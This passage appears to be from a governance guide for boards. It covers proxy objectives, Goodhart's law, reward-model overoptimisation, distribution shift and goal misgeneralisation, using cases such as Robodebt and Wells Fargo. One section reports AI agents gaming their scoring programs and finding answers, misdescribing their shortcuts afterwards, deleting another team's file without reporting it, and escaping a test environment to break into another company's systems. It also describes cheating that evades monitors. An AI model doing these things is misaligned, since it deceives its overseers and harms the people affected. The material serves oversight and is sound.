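The researchers then tested how much the label mattered. They trained three new models on the same data, changing only what each one had to predict, and looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

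| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The new model was better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones. A hospital board could choose between the two models without knowing how they worked, provided that somebody told it there was a choice.

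Human review corrected very little of the error. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with the same scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, the share would have been 26.9%. This matters to boards because they often hear that having a person make the final decision is a safeguard.

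The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result, so the problem was probably not limited to one hospital. On its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, without any new training technique.

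### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated, had a similar fault, although it involved no training. Its purpose was to recover benefits from people who had under-reported their earnings. Entitlement depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the government used tax records of annual income.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people referred to it by the Royal Commission, sets out the calculation. The system averaged a person's annual income over the fortnights of the year and compared the average with the income they had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the government invited the person to prove they had not under-reported, and demanded repayment if they failed to do so.

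A woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lose her job, and claim benefits for the second half, correctly reporting that she is earning nothing.

| | Actual earnings per fortnight | Earnings she reported | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | Not on benefits | A$1,000 |
| 13 fortnights on benefits | A$0 | A$0 | A$1,000 |

The system divides A$26,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so she appears to have concealed A$13,000. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, a simplification of the real rules, she would seem to owe A$450 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, when she owes nothing. Yet the averages add up to what she earned over the year, so a check against the tax records would find no error.

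Cases like hers were common. Peter Whiteford of the Australian National University analysed government data for the Royal Commission and found that almost nobody who had income while the scheme was running had completely stable earnings, and that many people received benefits for only part of a year, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

Robodebt was a fixed rule written by officials, not one found by a computer search. If a bank used the same arithmetic, it would not count as a model under SR 26-2. But the overseer's question is the same as for a trained system: what does it calculate instead of what we want, and for whom do the two differ? A board that asks this only about products labelled "AI" will miss systems like Robodebt.

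Officials knew of both the legal and the statistical objections before the scheme began. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports that the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, received advice in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Royal Commission found no evidence that Social Services passed this advice on at the time to the Department of Human Services, which had designed the scheme and would run it.

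Both objections did reach one minister. On 12 February 2015, Human Services sent a minute to Scott Morrison, then minister for social services. As the Royal Commission read it, the department acknowledged in the minute that this use of averaging required a change in the law and was likely to misstate what people earned in a fortnight. The same minute linked averaging to the business target, a plan for 866,857 reviews and savings of about A$1 billion. Morrison authorised officials to develop the proposal further.

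The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March left out these warnings. It did not mention averaging or any legal obstacle, and it stated that the scheme would not change how the government assessed income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had told Social Services officials that the revised proposal would not involve averaging, and had edited the text to match. The Commission judged this to be serious corrupt conduct. By 25 March, at least two of the officials he misled had realised that averaging was still part of the scheme, but by then they had accepted the argument that it was no different in principle from an existing practice. Staff had long used averages as a last resort, after looking for better evidence, whereas the new system used them without looking for it first.

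The committee approved the scheme on 25 March. It was one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio. Ministers relied mainly on the finance department's summaries and paid little attention to the attached proposals.

The two inquiries disagree about Morrison's role in this. The Royal Commission found that he knew about the earlier warning and should have asked why it had disappeared. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) concluded that he did not engage in corrupt conduct and was entitled to rely on his department's assurances. It added that if he had asked, officials would probably have told him they now better understood how the scheme complied with the law. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed the NACC's report as clearing him of the allegation that he misled cabinet.

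That prediction is plausible for a question about the law, where a minister without legal training has to accept the experts' answer. A question about the calculation would have been harder to deflect. If a minister had asked how the system would work out what someone earned in a particular fortnight, an honest official would have said that it divided the person's annual income by 26. The minister could then have tested that method on the example of someone who worked for half the year. An official could still have lied, but the lie would have been specific, and the finance department could have exposed it because its staff had to understand that the savings depended on averaging.

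Later reassurance from outside was also unsound. After heavy public criticism, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme and in April 2017 found it consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had intentionally misled that investigation. The *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* cites 220,439 reviews before 2017 and about 929,000 under the programmes that followed. In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging did not comply with the law. In 2020, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), the government decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

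Several recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme would give ministers the missing information. Each budget proposal should state whether it needs a change in the law and include any legal advice on that point. Departments should document the assumptions behind measures of this kind and the sources of their data. Where government automates decisions, it should make the business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. This last recommendation is the most relevant to proxies, because anyone who can read a rule can test it on an example.

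### Language models from a vendor

Robodebt's rule fits in a sentence, and the researchers who studied the health algorithm knew its objective. A firm that buys a language model has neither advantage. The model was trained in several stages with different objectives, and the vendor may not disclose the training examples, the instructions to the people who rated its answers, or the programs that checked its work. Even a candid vendor may not know exactly what the raters rewarded. If they tended to prefer long and confident answers, the model will have learned to produce them, although nobody wrote that down as a goal. The vendor also chose its objectives for a wide range of customers, so they are unlikely to match one buyer's purpose closely.

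Some vendors publish descriptions of how their models should behave. Such a description mainly records what the vendor hoped for. It becomes evidence about the objective if the vendor can explain how it used the description in training, for example by having raters score answers against it.

Buyers should not count on outsiders to find out what a system was optimised for. Obermeyer and colleagues observe that without an algorithm's training data, objective and method, independent researchers can only guess why it treats groups differently. Their paper did not name the product. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that eight of the top US health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment on the findings.

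Still, the buyer controls much of what goes on the page, including the purpose and the business target. It has usually compared several models, or several sets of instructions for one model, so it should know what measure it used to choose. It can ask the vendor what raters were supposed to prefer, which kinds of task had automatic checks, and whether any of the training resembled the buyer's intended use.

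A buyer can also look for a bad proxy without knowing the system's objective. The researchers needed to know the health algorithm's objective to explain the gap in chronic illness, but they could detect the gap with only the risk scores and the patients' records. Any hospital that bought the algorithm could have made the same comparison. Such checks may not need many records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* uses a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, to test a tool for spotting distorted labels. A bank could compare its chat assistant's answers with later outcomes, such as whether borrowers the assistant reassured went on to miss a payment.

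### Adequate and evasive answers

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, which its developers piloted on models of hospital readmission, includes the question of whether the prediction target is "an appropriate proxy for patient health care outcomes or needs". A director could adapt this question to almost any system, but judging the reply is difficult. Suppose a bank has bought a language model to answer borrowers' questions online. The replies below to the director's question are invented.

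| Question | An adequate answer | An evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did the board approve this system to do? | "Answer questions about existing loans. It must pass questions about new borrowing to staff." | "Transform the customer experience." |
| What did the vendor train it to do well on? | "Raters preferred clear and accurate answers, and we have seen their instructions. We don't know how they scored a model that admitted it was unsure." | "It's trained to be helpful and safe." |
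| How did you choose this version? | "Two loan officers marked four versions on 500 real questions. We took the one with the fewest false statements, although it was slower." | "It's the market leader." |
| What is the target of the team that runs it? | "To cut calls to staff by a fifth. That rewards ending conversations early, so we also count customers who call back within a week." | "The team is fully committed to quality." |
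| Who is most likely to be badly served by these measures? | "Borrowers in financial difficulty. They often begin with a simple question, and the system answers it and closes the chat." | "We haven't had any complaints." |
| What happens to these answers when the vendor changes the model? | "The contract gives us 30 days' notice, and we repeat the 500 questions before we switch." | "Updates only make it better." |

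The evasive answers could all be sincere. Most of them restate the purpose or cite a general sign of success. A director can respond by asking for one real customer for whom the measure and the purpose conflicted. The adequate answers name a quantity, a group of people or a gap in what the bank knows. If the vendor will not describe its training and the bank has not checked the results against its own records, the second line of the page should stay blank when it goes to the board.

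## What happens when a measure is pushed hard

Once the page is filled in, it usually shows a gap between what the board wants and what the developers and managers measure. The gap may do little harm for years. A measure can follow the goal closely until a computer, a sales force or a supplier starts trying to raise it. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, made this point about monetary policy in 1975, and people now apply Goodhart's law to schools, hospitals and AI. Overseers need to know more than the law itself, because measures fail in several ways and a remedy for one kind of failure may do nothing for another.

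### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional failure comes from picking the highest scores on an imperfect measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people play better on average, but the tallest people in a city are unlikely to be its best players, so the team improves less than the players' heights suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

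Extremal failure happens when the search reaches cases unlike those in which people first checked the measure. A wind gauge may read accurately in ordinary weather but too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. A company that uses such gauges to find the windiest site for a turbine will rely on them where they are least accurate. *Embedded Agency* treats this as the more frightening form, because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

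Causal failure occurs when someone raises a measure without affecting whatever made it informative. For example, a teacher can raise pupils' marks by altering them, without teaching the pupils anything. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), a paper on AI agents that write software, gives a less obvious example. Programs with many automatic tests tend to be reliable, because careful programmers write tests. But an agent told to add tests can do so without that care, by writing tests that always pass.

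Adversarial failure involves someone else with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of a British reward for dead cobras in colonial India. In the story, some people bred cobras to collect the reward, and the country ended up with more snakes than before.

A bank could encounter all four problems with its loan model. The version with the best test score may owe part of that score to luck. A model trained on small loans may misjudge very large ones. If people with long-standing telephone contracts tend to repay, persuading applicants to sign telephone contracts will not make them more likely to repay. Brokers may learn which answers get an application approved and coach their clients to give them.

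### Choosing the best of many

The regressional form is simple enough to calculate. Suppose developers build several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best on a test. Each version has a true value, meaning how well it would serve the bank, and its score is that value plus a random error. The error is unrelated to the true value, and both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of versions have a true value between −1 and 1.

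| Versions tested | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Half of the winner's score is luck. In general, the share of a high score that reflects true value is the variance of the value divided by the sum of the variances of the value and the error (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*). Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and both standard deviations here are 1, so the share is 1/(1 + 1), or one half.

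Testing more versions still helps, because the winner of 1,000 is about twice as good as the winner of 10. But the score overstates the winner's value by 2.3 instead of 1.1, so the more versions the developers test, the more disappointed a board will be if it approves the system because of its score. A more accurate test would select a better system and overstate its value less. If the standard deviation of the error were 0.5, the winner of 1,000 would score about 3.6 and have a true value of about 2.9.

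Developers can easily remove this overstatement by testing the winner again on new cases. Its luck does not carry over, so the second score would average 2.3. If a board paper gives only the score used to pick the winner, that score is inflated, and directors cannot tell by how much unless they know how many versions competed. The bank that chose its chat assistant with 500 real questions will develop the same problem more slowly if it reuses those questions for every update, because it will gradually favour versions that happen to suit them.

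### When more optimisation makes the result worse

In the table, true value rises with every extra version tested. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured a case in which it rises at first and then falls. Their experiment used language models of the GPT-3 generation, which are now very old, but few other experiments show the turning point so clearly.

The researchers wanted to know what happens when developers tune a language model to score highly on a reward model, the network that predicts which answers people prefer. Checking the results with real people would have taken a huge number of ratings, so the researchers used a large reward model, with 6 billion adjustable numbers, in their place. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on most of those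 judgements. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion adjustable numbers.

Next they optimised against a proxy. In the simplest method, called best-of-n, a language model writes n answers to the same request and the computer keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The researchers then looked up the gold scores of the kept answers. As the pressure increased, the gold score rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising, so anyone who watched only the proxy would have missed the decline.

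For best-of-n, this formula fitted the gold score well:

true score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far optimisation has moved the system's answers from its original ones. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The number α sets how quickly the true score improves at first, and β sets how quickly the improvement wears off. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true score is 1.6 at d = 2. It peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, falls back to 1.6 at d = 8 and returns to zero at d = 10, where the system is no better than it was before optimisation.

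These values of α and β are only illustrative. Best-of-n would need about 200 billion answers to each request to reach d = 5. The experiments went up to 60,000 answers, a d of about 3.2, and by then the true score had already started to fall with the weaker proxies. The researchers chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, the more common way to tune a model, followed a slightly different formula with the same rise and fall.

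Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. A proxy that learned from examples in which longer answers were always better will give high scores to very long answers, even ones far longer than any reader wants.

Larger proxies and more training data improved the results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy did little better than guessing. The usual penalty for moving a language model too far from its earlier state worked no better in this experiment than stopping sooner. The researchers calculated that collecting fresh ratings and retraining the proxy during the process should help, but they did not test this.

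The experiment probably understates the problem in one respect, because the gold model's scores were correct by definition, whereas real raters can prefer a confident answer to a correct one. The models were also too weak to manipulate their proxies deliberately, and the researchers warned that their formulas might fail for models that could. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall appears when developers tune a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

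### Rare but very large errors

The harm from a hard search also depends on the measure's worst errors. In the example of the 1,000 versions, suppose one test in 500 has a fault that adds 20 points to the score. The winner of 10 versions still has an average true value of about 1.1, because a fault is unlikely among so few tests. The winner of 100 averages about 1.5. The winner of 1,000 averages only about 0.6, because at least one test will probably be faulty and the version it benefits will win.

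Errors are heavy-tailed when very large ones are much more common than under a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that such errors in a measure can make searching for high scores harmful rather than just useless. If the errors follow a bell curve, the measure slowly becomes less informative among the top scorers, but if their tail is heavy enough, higher scores in that group can go with worse results.

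They also give a rough limit on how selective to be. If the correlation between measure and goal is ρ, choosing a smaller fraction of the candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the limit is the top 49%. Choosing the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule assumes heavy-tailed errors, so it would be far too cautious for many measures. But it shows why a high correlation in a vendor's presentation is weak evidence about the few cases at the very top.

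Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) similarly show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a language model can get an enormous score from it without becoming more useful, even if developers strictly limit how much tuning can change the language model. However, when they examined two publicly available reward models, the scores looked light-tailed. Their result therefore describes a risk with rewards that developers may use in future, not a failure that anyone has observed in these two models.

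An average error rate hides all of this. A director can ask what the largest errors were and whether a person has looked at the highest-scoring cases. If a fault has produced some of the scores, it will be easiest to find in those cases.

### AI systems that cheat on their tasks

Reward hacking is scoring well on an objective in a way its designers did not intend. Training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score, which can include cheating. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models from several developers interfered with the programs that scored their work or found the answers instead of solving the problem. On one set of tasks, METR first read the runs with suspiciously high scores. Where it found cheating, it read every other run of the same task and found far more, because many attempts to cheat had failed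 and so had not produced suspicious scores.

METR had the most evidence on o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. The model cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks and in about 30% of runs on another. On one task, it cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rate may have been higher on the second set because o3 could read the whole scoring program, though those tasks may also have been harder.

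Misunderstood instructions do not seem to explain this behaviour. After one such attempt, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan was what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time, though on some other tasks it gave justifications for what it had done. Adding an instruction not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. When METR described the same task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts, though it may have detected that the scenario was artificial. People who did METR's tasks were paid more for higher scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did, though people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

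The problem persists in newer models. In July 2026 The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported that five leading models tested by the UK government's AI Security Institute had all taken banned shortcuts in cybersecurity tasks. When the models were asked about the shortcuts later, their answers described them as wrong less than half the time, so a model's own account is a poor check on its conduct. The institute had not prompted any of the models to cheat, and it regards its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a similar warning about its own review of cheating in AI tests.

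The most recent comparison comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, launched on 1 December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are some of the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
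| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space on a shared system. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The agent had met its target, so a dashboard that showed only free space would have recorded a success.

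Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, so each model had at least 125 runs. That is too few to separate 0.8% from 1.1% with confidence, but chance cannot explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. A buyer can therefore reduce this risk considerably by choosing a different model. Knowing the developer is not enough to judge a model's risk, since Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

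A low rate of detected cheating may mean that the developer has trained a model that cheats less, or one whose cheating is harder to detect. METR warns that if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, they also reward cheating that the monitor misses. It cites early evidence that strong optimisation pressure has produced cheating that monitors miss. METR prefers to use the monitor to find weaknesses in the scoring program and then fix them. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes it harder to optimise directly for its results.

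Cheating in training may also have wider effects. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker, mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. It also says that in July OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. In 2025 METR described the cheating it saw as relatively benign because it was so easy to notice. After the Hugging Face incident, overseers should not assume that a model will cheat only inside the test.

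### Wells Fargo's sales targets

People under enough pressure to reach a number behave in much the same way. Wells Fargo, a large American bank, wanted its branches to sell each customer more products, such as savings accounts and credit cards. A sale is a reasonable proxy for a satisfied customer, since most people who open an account want one, but Wells Fargo pushed its branches very hard to increase sales.

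Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which a committee of independent directors produced with a law firm, describes how the bank pushed employees to meet sales targets. The targets generally required significant growth every year, and managers called them "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. The bank ranked regions, branches and employees by sales, and pay and promotion depended on the results. In some places senior bankers called their subordinates several times a day to ask about sales. Employees sold products that customers did not need, and some opened accounts without customers' permission.

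But another of the bank's measures, the funding rate, fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, as the sales targets became harder to meet. The funding rate was the share of new checking and savings accounts into which customers put more than a trivial amount of money. Growth in the targets slowed from 2013, and the bank also began to pay more attention to misconduct. By 2016 the funding rate was above 95%.

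The financial crisis came in the middle of that decline and might have left customers with less money to deposit, but it less easily explains the January figures. Every January the bank ran a campaign with higher daily sales targets, and in every year from 2008 the funding rate for that month was below the monthly average. January may differ from other months for other reasons, but a lower rate is what one would expect if pressure reduced the quality of sales.

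Senior managers blamed individual employees. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people for sales violations between January 2011 and March 2016 but kept its sales targets until September 2016, so those who remained still had to meet the targets. This resembles penalising a model for detected cheating without fixing the program that scores it.

The board saw little of this. In 2014, after critical newspaper articles, management first described sales practices to the directors as a noteworthy risk. In May 2015 the board's risk committee asked for the total number of dismissals in the retail bank. Management gave a figure of about 230, but the number for 2014 alone was 1,327. The directors learned the full number from the settlements with regulators in September 2016.

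This account of what the board knew comes from the board itself. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) calls the investigation only nominally independent. Advisers to shareholders had recommended votes against all four directors who supervised it, and the bank released the report two weeks before the annual meeting, so those directors had an obvious reason to emphasise what managers had withheld. The funding rates and dismissals are less open to this objection because they come from the bank's records.

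The directors acknowledge that management's assurances lacked detail and measures of progress, and that the board should have insisted on both. Even a director who knew nothing about retail banking could have asked in 2012 how many of the new accounts had any money in them.

### Every organisation manages by proxies

An experienced director may object that a board that rejected every imperfect measure would have nothing to manage by. Companies set sales targets, schools set examinations and hospitals track waiting times because they cannot directly measure what they want. Even the Wells Fargo report says that sales goals are not necessarily harmful.

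The objection is correct. Choosing the best of 10 versions gives a real improvement, and so did the early stages of optimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The danger depends on how hard someone pushes the measure and on whether a check outside the optimisation would reveal that the measure had stopped working. Wells Fargo set targets that it expected half its regions to miss, and its directors were not watching the funding rate.

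AI changes both of these conditions. A sales manager can try a few tactics in a year, while training can try millions of small adjustments and keep whatever raises the score. Most employees also have scruples and fear being caught, which limits what they will do to reach a target. Some models cheat in half of their test runs, so an overseer cannot assume that a model has an equivalent limit.

A useful check is one that nobody uses to train the system, choose between versions or set anyone's pay. It can be small and slow. A bank might have two loan officers read 50 of its chat assistant's conversations each month, picked at random, and ring the customers to ask whether they got what they needed. This check would stay informative partly because it would be far too expensive to use in training.

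Boards can easily spoil such a check by making it a target. If Wells Fargo had ranked its staff by funding rate, some would probably have moved small sums into new accounts. A board does better to investigate when the result is bad, and to replace the check from time to time. Some pressure on the check is unavoidable, because managers will know that the directors are watching it.

### Questions about pressure

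A director can put these questions to management without knowing how the system works.

1. How many versions did you try before you picked this one, and how did it score on cases that played no part in the choice? If nobody has run the second test, the score in the board paper is probably too high.
2. What happens to a team that misses its target? Dismissal, public rankings and targets that most teams miss are all signs of heavy pressure.
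3. The last time the score went up, what else did you measure, and did that improve too? In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the proxy alone gave no sign that the true score was falling.
4. Who has read the highest-scoring cases, and a sample of the rest? High scores showed METR which tasks to examine, but it found far more cheating once it read all the runs.
5. How has this system scored well without doing the job, and what did you change afterwards? "Nothing so far" may mean only that nobody has looked. If the developers penalised the model, ask whether they also repaired the scoring program.
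6. Which measure does nobody train on, choose by or get paid for, and who reports it to us? It should come from someone who does not answer to the team with the target.

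## Judging whether behaviour in testing will carry over to use

A system can have a sensible objective and an accurate test score and still fail in use, because it meets cases unlike those in the test. The overseer's third question is therefore about generalisation: whether the behaviour will hold in use. Nobody can settle this completely, since next year's cases don't exist yet. But some tests provide much better evidence than others, and a director who knows which kind the developers ran can work out what the result leaves uncertain.

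### Where the test cases come from

Developers can test the loan model on the loans they trained it on, on similar loans they held back, on later loans, or on loans from a different setting.

A good score on the training data shows very little about how a model will perform in use. A model that stored every borrower's name alongside the outcome would score perfectly on old loans but be useless for a new applicant.

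To rule this out, developers usually hold some data back. They might train on 8,000 of 10,000 past loans, chosen at random, and test on the other 2,000. A good result supports the claim that the model will do about as well, on average, on other loans from the same source. But a random split puts the same branches, years and economic conditions in both sets. If the bank made all 10,000 loans during a boom, neither the training data nor the test covers a recession.

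An out-of-time test uses cases from after the training period. For example, the developers might train the model on loans from 2021 to 2023 and test it on loans from 2024. This shows whether the model still performed well despite changes between the two periods, such as in interest rates. If little changed, the test was hardly more demanding than a random split. Out-of-time tests can also be slow, because the final outcome of a three-year loan made today will not be known until 2029.

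The most demanding option is to test the system in a different setting. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) describes a test of six medical language models in English and in Hausa, a West African language. All six gave competent answers in English. One of the most advanced models also followed the clinical guidelines in Hausa, so the problem lay with the kind of model that a poorly funded clinic can run, rather than with the language itself. The paper calls a safety claim based on English tests "not false so much as inapplicable" for such a clinic. The study covered only three medical conditions and 128 responses, so it can't establish how often patients would get bad advice, but it gives buyers a reason to test the version they will run, in the language their customers use.

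| Test cases | What a good score supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model fits the cases it learned from | Whether it works on any new case |
| Held-out data from the same source | It works on similar cases from the same period | Any change in customers or conditions |
| Later data | It coped with the changes that occurred in between | Changes that have not happened yet |
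| Data from a different setting | It works in that setting | Every other setting |

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it handles in use. It can result from changes in the world, such as a recession, or from the firm's own actions, such as advertising loans to a new group of customers.

Before a model is used, developers can run stress tests, which probe a particular weakness instead of measuring average performance. For the loan model, they could compare its accuracy for salaried and self-employed applicants, or test it only on loans from a bad year. They could also change one detail of an application that should not matter, such as the day of the week it arrived, and see whether the prediction changes.

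### Models that score alike and behave differently

Stress tests matter even when the training data suit the intended use, because the data may not determine how the model behaves elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data.

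Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. Suppose that each infected person infects β others a day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. Early in the epidemic, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of about β − 1/D. If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the rate is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If β is 0.7 and D is 2, it is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Both versions fit the early data equally well, so checking against those data can't show which is right. But in the standard model of epidemics, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first version and under 5% in the second.

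D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in much larger models. They trained 50 image-recognition models that differed only in their random seed, an arbitrary number that determines the weights' starting values, among other things. On ordinary photographs not used in training, the models averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's score on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones.

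The researchers also trained 15 versions of a system that predicts kidney injury from hospital records, and all scored similarly on the standard test. They then altered the recorded time of day in the test data and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell by different amounts in different versions. Even when two versions differed only in their seed, the alterations mostly changed their decisions about different patients or at different times. The timing of a blood test depends partly on a hospital's routine, so a model that relies on it may fail in a hospital with a different routine. A version trained without the time information did equally well on the standard test, so this reliance was avoidable.

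A stress test result applies only to the trained model that was tested, not to the method that produced it. If a vendor retrains a model, even on the same data, the buyer should repeat the stress tests.

How far this applies to current language models is less clear. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small models that differed only in their random seeds. The models learned relationships between 5,175 cities, such as distances, and then a new task about the angles between them. Each training example for the new task used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world. On new examples of the same kind, the median model was right 89% of the time. On examples that mixed the two groups, each model's best accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Pre-training error was little help in picking the models that generalised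 best. Only two of the top 15 were among the 27 with the lowest error.

Other results are more reassuring. *PolyPythias* (2025) examined 50 training runs of language models with up to 410 million weights and found them highly consistent across seeds, apart from a few outliers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models' predictions became more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models did not. But models can agree on ordinary text and still differ on unusual cases, as the image models did on pixelated photographs. The models in *PolyPythias* and in Yang and Park's study are far smaller than those a bank would buy today, so neither study can show how much the seed matters for a commercial product.

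### The agent that ran past the coin

A system can also fail in a new setting while keeping all of its skill. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play a simple video game. The agent started at the left of each level and had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end. It earned points only for reaching the coin.

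After training, the agent reached the coin reliably. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had always earned the same score, and going right was apparently easier to learn. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its capabilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

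The objective was correct here, so a director who checked only the objective would have found nothing wrong. The fault was in the training examples, where the intended goal happened to coincide with another, so there was no way to tell the two apart from the examples.

A single success rate can hide this. *CoinRun* (2023), a later repetition of the experiment, reports that the agent got the coin in 59% of levels. That is weak evidence of partial success, because a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got the coin by accident in 55.5%.

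More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the result, spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough. But developers can vary the right feature only if they have noticed that it never changes. People who know the business may be better placed than the developers to notice this.

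Suppose a bank trains an agent to handle complaints and rewards it only when it solves the customer's problem. If a refund solved the problem in every training case, the agent may learn to give refunds. Then a customer reports that a thief has opened an account in their name. An agent that has lost its competence might send a muddled reply, which staff would probably notice. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal would refund a fee, thank the customer and close the case. Langosco and colleagues consider this second kind of failure potentially more dangerous, because the system can use its abilities to bring about a bad result.

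The two failures also need different remedies. More training on fraud cases might fix the confusion, but the agent that gives refunds needs examples in which a refund is the wrong answer. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows how to tell the two failures apart. The researchers scored their agents on both the intended goal and the suspected wrong one, to check that poor results were not just due to incompetence. The bank could do the same by counting how many of the complaints that the agent handled badly ended in a refund.

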